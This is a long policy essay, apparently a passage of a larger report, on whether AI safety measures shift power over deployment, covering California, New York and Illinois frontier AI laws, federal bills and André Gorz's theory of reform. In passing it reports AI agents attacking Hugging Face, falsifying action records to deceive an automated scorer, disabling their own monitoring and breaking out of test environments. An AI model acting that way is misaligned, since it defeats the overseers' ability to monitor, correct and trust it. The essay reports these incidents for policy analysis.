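A failure can lead to restraint only if people find out about it. The Medicare breach happened in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, so the breach could not have changed its policy in those three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show further delays and worries within the government.

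Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from people doing safety work. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk and colleagues had access to more than a thousand unredacted records of the agents' actions. The agents had tried to falsify such records to deceive the automated scorer, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. Without a careful investigation, even OpenAI might have misunderstood parts of what happened.

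Withholding all safety work would therefore be a poor way to get a warning. In the example above, *q* has to include the chance that someone notices and understands the small failure. If *q* is 0.3 when everyone knows about the failure, but only half of such failures become known, the effective value is 0.15. The expected harm without safety work then rises from 710 to 860, which is more than the 800 expected with it. Classifiers and other preventive measures may reduce the number of warnings, but monitoring and investigation make people more likely to learn from the ones they get.

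The investigation still depended on OpenAI's permission. The company could remove any non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They took no payment. They did not examine earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms. The reader wanted a neutral body to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates air crashes, and wanted the law to require this if companies would not agree.

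METR has called for something similar on a voluntary basis. It wants developers to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

The California suit could make voluntary disclosure less attractive. Bonta complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the full extent of the danger, but he also relies on the company's voluntary disclosures. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had disabled their monitoring, and its finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Another developer's lawyers might reasonably advise that publishing less is safer. A legal duty to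 report such incidents would change that advice, because hiding one would then carry its own penalty.

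## Whether safety practices spread to rivals and into law

A legal duty binds every developer the law covers, while a voluntary safeguard binds only the developers that choose it. A 2026 forum post, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, uses this difference to argue against relying on safety research. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Like the entrenchment argument, the post concludes that safety work can leave the world worse off, but it gets there by the opposite route. It has four premises:

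- Developers with more capable models improve them faster than developers with less capable ones.
- Careful developers, which hold to higher safety standards, improve their models more slowly than reckless ones.
- Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Without strong campaigning and policy work, careful developers will adopt more of the safeguards that researchers invent than reckless developers will.

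If researchers show that models need an extra round of testing, careful developers add the tests and slow down, while reckless ones carry on. The gap between them then widens, because investors back the leader and its better models speed up its research. With less safety research, careful developers would be only slightly slower, so a lucky breakthrough could still put one of them in front. With both safety research and enforcement, all developers would slow down. The post concludes that the leading developer will tend to be most reckless when safety research is strong and regulation is weak. It recommends more money for lobbying and policy work, ideally without cutting safety research.

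### When caution slows a developer

If the post is right, safeguards hold a careful developer back while its rivals expand. That would contradict P2, the premise that a developer uses a safety measure to deploy more, or sooner.

Which of these happens depends mostly on what would otherwise have stopped the developer from releasing a model. Anthropic had said it would not sell a Mythos-class model widely without safeguards, so Fable 5's classifiers removed an obstacle and brought in revenue that could help pay for the next model. A developer that would have released the model anyway gains much less from the same classifiers but still has to run them. Some measures remove no obstacle, and the post's example is Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department.

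The amount of computing power a safeguard uses also matters. Suppose a developer's models become twice as capable every six months, and that diverting some of its computing power to safety slows this progress in proportion. After two years, a developer with no safeguards has models 16 times as capable as at the start. One that uses 1% of its computing power for safeguards, roughly the overhead of Anthropic's newest classifiers, reaches 15.6 times. One that uses 20%, as OpenAI reportedly does for its new monitoring, reaches only 9.2 times. On these assumptions, the classifiers would hardly affect a developer's competitive position, but the monitoring could determine whether it leads or falls behind.

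So far the careful developers have not fallen behind. Anthropic's framework scored highest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues graded, and in April 2026 Anthropic had a model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations. The post accepts that the top companies have similar capabilities but doubts that this will last. Its weakest point is the assumption that recklessness doesn't set a developer back, when skipping safety work may lose more time to accidents than it saves. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it is now defending itself against California in court.

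The fourth premise is easier to examine because we can check whether other developers copy safeguards when no law requires them to.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

In October 2026 Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, finds the launch post unusually frank about how Moonshot measured and then reduced the model's ability to write working exploits.

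Moonshot could not simply have copied Anthropic's classifiers, because it publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and anyone who downloads them can run the model without a classifier. A developer that publishes weights has to make the model itself less dangerous before release. Even then, a skilled user may be able to train some of the removed ability back in.

Law is the least likely explanation for Moonshot's decision. The American state laws on frontier AI let developers choose their safeguards, and none requires them to remove hacking material from training. Chinese officials may have pressured Moonshot privately, but there is no public evidence that they did.

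Imitation is more plausible. Anthropic had spent the spring explaining that it had restricted a model because of its hacking ability, so any developer with a similar model knew that people would ask about hacking. Chinese companies had also taken up the general idea of managing such risks earlier. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) records that 17 of them had made voluntary safety commitments by January 2025.

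Moonshot could have made the same decision out of self-interest. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports the decision amid growing fears that more autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking. If criminals used Kimi in a famous attack, foreign governments might ban it and businesses might stop using it. Moonshot also gave up little that its customers wanted, since most of them need a model for writing software, not hacking it.

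The previous Kimi model scored 33% on the same test, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain (9.5 of 57.5 points) and still released a model far better at hacking than the one it replaced. This fits P1 and P2 quite well, because the reduction made publishing the weights easier to defend.

The example counts against the post's fourth premise, but only for safeguards that take little time or money, since Moonshot did not pause its training or hold the model back. Such safeguards seem likely to spread without a law if they make a release easier to defend, but reckless developers have good reason to avoid more demanding ones. The post's argument is therefore strongest for measures such as long delays and expensive monitoring, where a law would matter most.

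### From company policies to state law

Safety frameworks spread in much the same way before they became law. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to write frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk. In January 2025, Pistillo wrote that governments might incorporate these voluntary policies into regulation. Pistillo cited a draft code of practice under the European Union's AI Act that would commit its signatories to adopting a safety framework.

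California did this in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. The law applies to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue of more than $500 million, counting their affiliates. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each one to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes its approach to thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards it applies. The statute refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so the company still chooses them.

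California now requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its framework risked only embarrassment. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it, so people harmed by a model cannot sue under this section. A developer can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement partly addresses the problem Zhu found, that developers often weakened their promises without announcing it.

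New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California acted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's model, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The legislature then replaced the original text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The maximum for later violations will be $3 million instead of $30 million. A developer that fails to file a required disclosure statement also faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, under the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

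Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same template but adds a yearly audit that no other state requires. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) adds that developers must publish results from these audits and that their frameworks must cover the risks of using models internally. Developers also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

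| Law | Main duties | Maximum civil penalty | Start | Direct power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and comply with it; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework; report serious incidents | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a framework and comply with it; report serious incidents; annual audit | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | No |

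The state laws could still discourage a release indirectly. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that crosses a certain threshold without strong protections, and then releases one anyway, California's attorney general can sue. But a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and a far smaller share for the largest. Public proof that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

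These laws also give developers an incentive to make vague promises. A developer that makes precise and demanding promises takes on more legal risk than one whose framework is full of phrases such as "may consider", because the attorney general has more to enforce. This is a legal version of the forum post's complaint about uneven adoption. Illinois's auditors will likewise have little to check if a company's promises commit it to very little. A common standard would remove the incentive, because developers could no longer lower their legal risk by promising less.

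### What the lawmakers gave up

Earlier bills in California and New York would have restricted releases directly. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. Newsom vetoed it. The original RAISE Act contained a similar ban on deployment, which the replacement text left out.

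SB 53 also became weaker on its way through the legislature. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Another amendment requires developers to report some kinds of incident only if they cause harm, which excludes near misses of those kinds. Developers also no longer have to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally, and instead give the state confidential summaries.

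Companies took different sides on these bills. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic asked for changes and then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed, although the official sponsors were three advocacy groups, according to a California Senate analysis. In New York, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz set out to defeat Alex Bores, one of the RAISE Act's sponsors, when he ran for Congress.

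Anthropic's support for SB 53 is consistent with both the hopeful and the suspicious account of company safety work. The company already had a published framework, so it had to do relatively little to comply, while competitors without one had to do more. A company would have good reason to want such a law if it believed careful developers lose ground to reckless ones, or if it wanted a mild law in place before anyone passed a strict one.

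### The withdrawal of June 2026

While states were writing laws about documents, the federal government turned to export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners and have nothing to do with safety frameworks. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department used these controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored both on 1 July.

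This was a stronger check in that Anthropic could not lift it alone. It also worked faster than any of the state laws could have. A court might take years to resolve a dispute over a framework, whereas Commerce took the models away within days.

However, a new classifier designed to stop the jailbreak that led to the withdrawal helped bring the models back, so the episode fits P1 and P2 even though the government made the decision. Whether their return was good depends on whether the jailbreak was the main danger, and the government has published too little about its reasoning for outsiders to judge.

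The same month, the Trump administration had issued an executive order that described early government access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the withdrawal, and the government's request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6, gave companies a strong reason to cooperate. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the outcome as licensing in practice. The White House has since gone further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That is a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins.

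Executive power of this kind is quick but unreliable. The same administration had punished Anthropic in February for refusing to loosen a safety restriction. Without a published standard, a government can withdraw a model because it is dangerous, because the company has annoyed officials, or because they want a concession on something else. The government can also stop using the power whenever it likes. A statute with clear criteria and a right of appeal would restrain the government as well as the companies.

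### Three federal proposals

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for such a statute, none of which has become law. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | How the government could stop a release |
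|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | It could block a dangerous model, but would set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | It could withhold the approval that every advanced model would need |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |

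The MONITOR Act differs most from current law because a developer can't release a model until the government acts. Under the other two proposals, a developer can release a model unless the government intervenes, so an overworked regulator would let most models through. MONITOR protects the public better if regulators are slow or short of staff, but a slow regulator could also hold back a harmless and useful model.

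The SAFE AI Act goes further in other respects. Government evaluators would test models before both internal deployment and public release, so a company could not avoid the law by keeping its best model to itself. Developers would have to meet government safety standards and be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

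The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If Anthropic kept releasing a new flagship model about every 11 weeks, as it did between June and November, it would release about seven more in that time.

Unlike earlier proposals, all three would leave stronger state laws in place. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that when Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, its sponsors wanted uniform national standards "to avoid a patchwork of state regulations". A Senate draft in September would have created a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington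 block unsafe models*).

It is uncertain whether the bills will pass. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the others have none. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump could veto a bill. His administration has resisted most binding rules while keeping informal power over AI releases.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The best evidence that companies try to set the terms of regulation is a bill Anthropic wrote. In October, Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft's main test. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological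 weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Politico noted that this language mirrors California's SB 53. In SB 53, the figures help define the catastrophic risks that a developer's framework must address, so a high figure only narrows what the framework has to cover. In Anthropic's draft, they would limit when the government could act at all. Reusing a definition that was fairly harmless in a transparency law could therefore make it much harder for the government to block a release.

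The procedure would also have made it hard to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The draft required the court to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how releasing it might harm them. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model.

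The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Hashim argues that this could prevent stronger regulation and arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Before the draft, Commerce had withdrawn two of Anthropic's models without going to court. That treatment makes it more reasonable for the company to want a judge to review such decisions, but judicial review does not require such a high threshold or a ban on future standards.

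Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" that it had supported publicly since June. Hashim also says the draft has good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. After critics attacked the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said its language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Less than two months later, Congress had three proposals that were stricter than the draft and left stronger state laws alone, and it has so far not accepted the terms Anthropic sought.

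### Whether law enforces company practice or ratifies it

Company practice clearly gave lawmakers something to enforce. SB 53 would have been much harder to write if no developer had produced a framework, because legislators would have had to invent both the document and the duty to follow it. Schiff reasoned similarly in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), where he called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted legislation to require them of every company. In this way, a voluntary measure can become a legal minimum for rivals that would never have adopted it.

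But legislatures in both California and New York first passed bills that would have forbidden some releases, and both states ended up with weaker laws, under which companies describe and follow their own rules. This is the closest thing to a real case of P4, the premise that a safety measure makes an attainable stronger check less likely. The stronger check was attainable enough to reach both governors' desks, and a legal version of the safety framework replaced it.

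It is much less clear that the frameworks caused the retreat. Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it singled out the largest and most expensive models instead of the riskiest uses. He did not say that companies were already doing enough. California and New York also had reasons to fear driving away a valuable industry, and large companies would have lobbied against a ban on releases even without safety teams. The frameworks made a milder law easy to draft, but a governor who wanted one could probably have found another template.

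Illinois's frontier AI law suggests that a mild law need not prevent stricter ones, even without a famous accident to persuade legislators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes how closely the state followed the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws. Illinois added compulsory audits within a year of California's SB 53, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

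The accidents then made people willing to demand more. In a letter of 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They acknowledged that companies had made progress on voluntary transparency but said it would keep falling short without such standards. Jacobs made the same complaint when she announced the SAFE AI Act, saying that companies "write their own rules while their own models break out of test environments" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). She treats voluntary safeguards as a reason to legislate because models broke out despite them.

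The two readings therefore fit different stages. In 2025 and early 2026, state laws mostly codified what careful developers already did, though they made those developers' promises enforceable and extended them to less careful rivals. The Illinois audits and the federal proposals go beyond company practice. If Congress passes one of those proposals roughly as written, the mild state laws will look like a first step. If it passes a law closer to Anthropic's draft, with a high threshold for blocking a model and no room for stricter state rules, the language of SB 53 will have helped limit what governments can do.

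## Which safety measures shift power over deployment

The Austrian-French philosopher André Gorz tried to distinguish reforms that lead to further change from reforms that end there, in *Strategy for Labor* (published in French in 1964) and later essays such as "Reform and Revolution" (1968). Western Europe was in a long boom, and Gorz had lost patience with socialists who were still waiting for capitalism to collapse. He thought capitalism still had crises but could now keep them from becoming "explosively acute".

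Some on the French left refused to fight for immediate improvements because they feared that any partial victory would make the system more bearable and therefore stronger. The same fear lies behind P4, the premise that a safety measure makes an attainable stronger check less likely. *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution* (Engler and Engler, 2021) quotes Gorz's reply that such fears "reflect fossilized thinking". Gorz thought the system absorbed some partial victories but not others. If it absorbed them all, he argued, present struggles could never lead to a different society.

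Gorz defines a reformist reform as one that limits its aims to what is practicable within the existing system. A non-reformist reform starts from what people need, and it changes who holds power. *Non-Reformist Reforms and Struggles over Life, Death, and Democracy* (Akbar, 2023) quotes Gorz's view that it requires "new centers of democratic power" and "a restriction on the powers of State or Capital". His favourite example was workers' control over production. A workers' committee that can veto dismissals takes a decision away from the factory's owner, which a pay rise does not do.

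Luxemburg judged reforms largely by the aim they served. In *Revolutionary Futures*, a talk to students, Li (2026) reads her as denying that any universal test can identify revolutionary reforms. Gorz agreed that the aim mattered, but he also asked whether a reform changes who decides and whether it leaves people better placed to win the next one, both of which an outsider can check. He wanted reforms to be "dynamic phases in a process of struggle, not ... resting stages". On this view, the sick pay in Bismarck's insurance law mattered less than the provision for mutual funds, which gave the socialists something to organise.

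Gorz's standard is unclear in borderline cases, as Engler and Engler admit. He thought a programme to build 500,000 homes could support or oppose capitalism, depending on whether it expropriated the landowners and made construction a public service.

### Five questions for a safety measure

Campaigners against prisons and policing have turned the distinction into a checklist. Critical Resistance (2022), an American group, publishes charts that separate reforms that extend the reach of policing from steps that reduce it. Abolitionist Futures' *Reformist reforms vs. abolitionist steps for UK policing* marks body cameras as a failure, partly because they encourage the idea that policing makes people safe if officers do it properly. Critics of AI companies make much the same argument about classifiers.

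These charts count any growth in policing against a reform. An AI version could count growth in deployment against a safety measure, but a developer can deploy more and remain just as easy to stop. For entrenchment, it matters more who can stop a release. Gorz's two tests then become five questions:

- **Removal:** Can the developer remove the measure alone?
- **Information:** Does it give outsiders information they lacked?
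- **Stopping condition:** Does it name a condition under which deployment stops?
- **Cost:** Does it cost the developer something when triggered?
- **Next step:** Does it make a further limit easier to impose?

To shift power over deployment, a safety measure must be able to stop a release and be hard for the developer to remove. A threshold does little to limit a developer who can rewrite it a week before launch, and even a permanent rule leaves the deployment decision with the developer if it never blocks a release.

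Information matters because people can't contest a decision they don't know about. Working Library's *Strategy for Labor*, an essay on Gorz's book, argues that body cameras don't make an unaccountable armed force less deadly. Cameras help outsiders only if the police have to release the footage and someone can act on it. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) is similarly sceptical about transparency in computing, because companies can keep building bigger and more opaque systems that then need explaining. It argues that compulsory audits would probably need state enforcement.

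How much a developer gives up by following a safety measure helps to distinguish a real limit from a promise not to do something the developer never wanted to do. This is a rough guide, since a developer can give up a lot to follow a useless rule.

The last question is about preparation. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should get ready to regulate AI by requiring companies to report information, protecting whistleblowers and building the capacity to test models before release. These institutions take years to build, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious may run out of time. Winter and Bullock expect the measures to place only a negligible burden on companies, so they would do badly on cost but well on preparing for the next step. They also think that very powerful AI will probably do more good than harm and want to avoid overregulating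 it in the short term, which shows that someone can want a stronger check to be available without wanting to use it yet.

Technical work can also help prepare for limits on deployment. *Akash's Shortform* quotes Anthropic as saying it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This statement commits Anthropic to very little, because it can change its mind and nobody can yet verify such a pause. But Anthropic also plans research on the systems that verification would need, and if these worked, governments could use them whatever Anthropic later decided. Mowshowitz considers the present tools for slowing AI poor, and has long argued for preparing now so that the option exists.

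### Six measures compared

The table gives typical answers for six measures. A "yes" shifts power away from the developer on every question except the one about removal, where a "no" does.

| Measure | Can the developer remove it alone? | New information for outsiders? | Condition that stops deployment? | Cost when triggered? | Further limit easier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary classifier | Yes | Little | No, it blocks single answers | Small | Slightly, because a law could require it |
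| Usage policy | Yes | Little | No, it excludes uses or customers | Sometimes a large contract | Rarely |
| Internal evaluation | Yes | Only if the developer publishes it | Only if the developer sets one and keeps to it | A delayed launch, if the developer acts | If published |
| Outside audit with deep access | Yes, unless a law requires it | Yes, for whoever gets the report | Not by itself | Lost trust or customers | Yes, because it trains auditors |
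| Mandatory incident reporting | No | Yes | No | Bad publicity, possibly lawsuits | Yes, because it builds a record |
| Required approval before release | No | Yes, at least for the regulator | Yes | Lost sales during the delay | Yes, because the regulator can tighten the conditions |

Adding up the answers would be misleading, as the usage policy shows. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract because it refused to allow two military uses of Claude. The refusal also restricted the state, which counts in a reform's favour under Gorz's definition. But the company kept the decision for itself, and it could drop both exceptions at any time without asking the people they protect from surveillance.

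An internal evaluation can achieve more than its row in the table suggests, as OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra showed. Incident reporting doesn't stop anything directly, but it affects nearly every other check. A court cannot punish a break-in nobody has heard of, and a regulator deciding whether to approve a model would want to know what the previous one did.

The row for required approval describes a well-designed rule, one that puts the burden of proof on the developer and covers both internal use and public release.

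### A classifier that the law requires

Suppose a legislature requires every developer of a powerful model to run a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons. A developer could no longer remove the classifier on its own authority, as it could a voluntary one, but the classifier would still block individual answers rather than releases. The developer could also tell customers and courts that it had complied with the law, which is a better defence than pointing to its own safety framework. A weak legal requirement could therefore entrench deployment more than a voluntary classifier does.

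The details of the law could reverse this. If the classifier had to withstand a fixed period of attack by government testers before the model could go on sale, the law would contain a stopping condition and would work much like required approval.

The same law would also affect some companies far more than others. A duty to keep a classifier running would be close to a ban for a company like Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights. A company that sells access through its own servers would only have to keep doing what it already does. Companies that sell access this way would therefore have a commercial reason to lobby for the law, so their support would not be good evidence that it restrains them.

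### A company that publishes a test its own model failed

Publishing a failure is voluntary and stops nothing, but it is a stronger measure than that suggests because a company cannot take back what it has published. The ability to remove a measure matters less when its main effect is to give other people information. California's attorney general, for example, now uses OpenAI's disclosures against it in court, although OpenAI could have kept them private.

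If a company publishes a safety failure a month before launch, customers and legislators can object while the decision is still open. Anthropic disclosed the British testers' progress against Fable 5's safeguards only when the model went on sale.

The company also chooses which failures to publish. Publishing a fault it found and fixed is good advertising, and may persuade people that no outside check is necessary. A company gives up more when it publishes a failure it has not fixed, or one despite which it released the model. Even self-serving disclosures have some value if they are regular, because people notice when they stop and a legislature can make them compulsory, as California did with safety frameworks.

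### An audit that mainly reassures investors

Brundage and colleagues, who proposed audits with deep access, count more confident investment among the benefits. Suppose auditors inspect a developer's models and records, find its safeguards adequate and send a confidential report to its investors. The report gives outsiders new information, but these outsiders make money when the company deploys more, and the people whom a misused model might harm learn nothing.

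Investors have power over a developer because they can refuse to fund it after a bad report, and it cannot overrule them. But they would presumably use this power to protect their returns, which a danger to other people may not threaten. Gorz asked for an extension of popular power, whereas investors in a frontier developer already have plenty of influence. The question about information should therefore also cover which outsiders get it and what they can do with it.

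On its own, the confidential audit probably entrenches deployment, since it brings in money and leaves every decision with the company. Requiring the company to send the same report to a regulator and publish the main findings would change that at little extra expense. Even the confidential version trains people to audit frontier developers, and a state will need those people if it later makes audits compulsory, as Illinois will in 2028.

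### How a measure is won

The five questions don't cover how people win a reform, which Gorz cared about a great deal. Engler and Engler give the example of a raise of a dollar an hour. Workers who win it through a bitter strike also learn what they can do together, which they wouldn't learn if their employer simply granted it. Gorz warned that capitalism could absorb even workers' control if a government decreed it and officials ran it.

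The purpose of a campaign matters too. In *A Horizon Beyond Legalism*, Akbar imagines a coalition demanding a 5% cut in a city's police budget. One group wants the cut as a step towards abolishing the police, and another hopes that a slightly smaller force will regain public trust. Only the first group is likely to keep campaigning after the coalition wins the cut.

AI safety does badly by this standard. Engineers, company policy staff, officials and a few advocacy groups have produced most of the measures in the table. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, it took a decision away from the company for 19 days but gave no one else a standard to invoke the next time. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the people who warned about AI did so before they had built a broad coalition that could turn public anxiety and anger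 into political action.

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* questions whether advocates should ask only for what seems feasible. It recounts frequent claims that a pause was politically unrealistic and that advocates should settle for nudges in the right direction. Advocates then proposed California's SB 1047, which the essay describes as fairly light-touch, and the governor vetoed it. The veto weakens the claim that modest demands reliably succeed, though it does not establish that a bolder demand would have done better.

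Gorz's ideal is also hard to apply to AI. Workers can run a factory committee because they know the factory, but most citizens cannot judge whether a classifier protects well enough against a biological attack, so they have to rely on experts. They can still elect the people who appoint those experts and insist that the experts explain their decisions in public.

### A state that depends on the industry

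Luxemburg would object that a legal duty constrains companies only as far as the state enforces it. She thought the state served the owners of capital, and governments today also want the models for their own use and fear losing the industry. A regulator might never refuse an approval, or might copy its standards from the companies it regulates.

Gorz conceded much of this. He wrote that any victory could be "whittled down, denatured, absorbed" in the long run unless the movement followed it with new offensives. "The risk must be run," he added, "for there is no other way." Another difficulty is that his supporters often stop campaigning after a partial victory. Engler and Engler note that some never return and others take jobs administering the reform they won.

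But a state can depend on an industry without obeying it. Akbar describes the view of Nicos Poulantzas, a Greek sociologist who thought the state reflected the balance of power between classes, so popular struggles could influence its laws and institutions. He rejected the ideas that the state is a tool of one class or a neutral referee. His view fits the events of 2026 better than Luxemburg's does. The federal government punished Anthropic, two courts disagreed about whether it could, and California sued OpenAI. A state that simply served AI companies would not have acted this way, though one that wanted control of AI for itself might have.

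Luxemburg's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks passing a law is enough. Statutes are still stronger than company policies, since a company that can weaken a statute can rewrite its own policy far more easily. But the objection does affect how the statute should be designed. To get approval, a company has to win over only one office. If the law makes incident reports public, journalists, insurers, courts and foreign governments can use them even when the regulator does nothing. People who expect the regulator to be weak should want public reporting alongside approval.

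### Measures that save lives without shifting power

A classifier that prevents a deadly attack is worth having, whoever controls it. Gorz's distinction is no argument against such measures, and he criticised radicals who refused immediate gains. The five questions help identify measures that shift power, but a measure can be worth adopting for other reasons.

The defence is weaker when one reform takes the place of another. In American courts, cash bail keeps people in jail before trial if they can't pay, so reformers proposed replacing it with algorithms that predict who will miss a court date or be rearrested. In *Data Science as Political Action*, Green (2018) objects that this only changes how courts choose whom to detain, when they could have ended cash bail and pretrial detention instead. By 2018 more than 100 advocacy groups had publicly opposed using the algorithms. In 2020 the Pretrial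 Justice Institute, which had promoted them for years, also stopped supporting them.

Green argues that we should compare a reform with other possible reforms, not just with doing nothing. He is answering a defense people often give of such tools, that the perfect should not be the enemy of the good. He likens the usual approach to a greedy algorithm, which always takes the best immediate step and can get stuck on top of a small hill because every path to a higher one starts by going down.

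AI safety measures do not usually compete in this way. A court has to choose some method of deciding whom to detain, but a country can have good classifiers and also require approval before deployment. The engineers who improve classifiers are also not the people who draft laws, so one kind of work does not take time from the other. The measures do compete when someone offers one in exchange for the other, as in a bill that accepts company safeguards and overrides stricter state laws.

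They could also compete through public opinion, as P4 predicts. Suppose a classifier prevents 100 deaths a year, and an approval law would prevent another 10,000. The classifier would then increase deaths overall only if it lowered the chance of having the law by more than one percentage point. No study has been precise enough to rule out an effect that small for AI. But the 100 lives are much more certain than the 10,000, and the classifier might instead make the law more likely by giving legislators something to require.

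The defender is therefore right that developers should build the classifier. But the lives it saves do not justify leaving release decisions to the developer, because the classifier could stay on under a law that required approval for releases.
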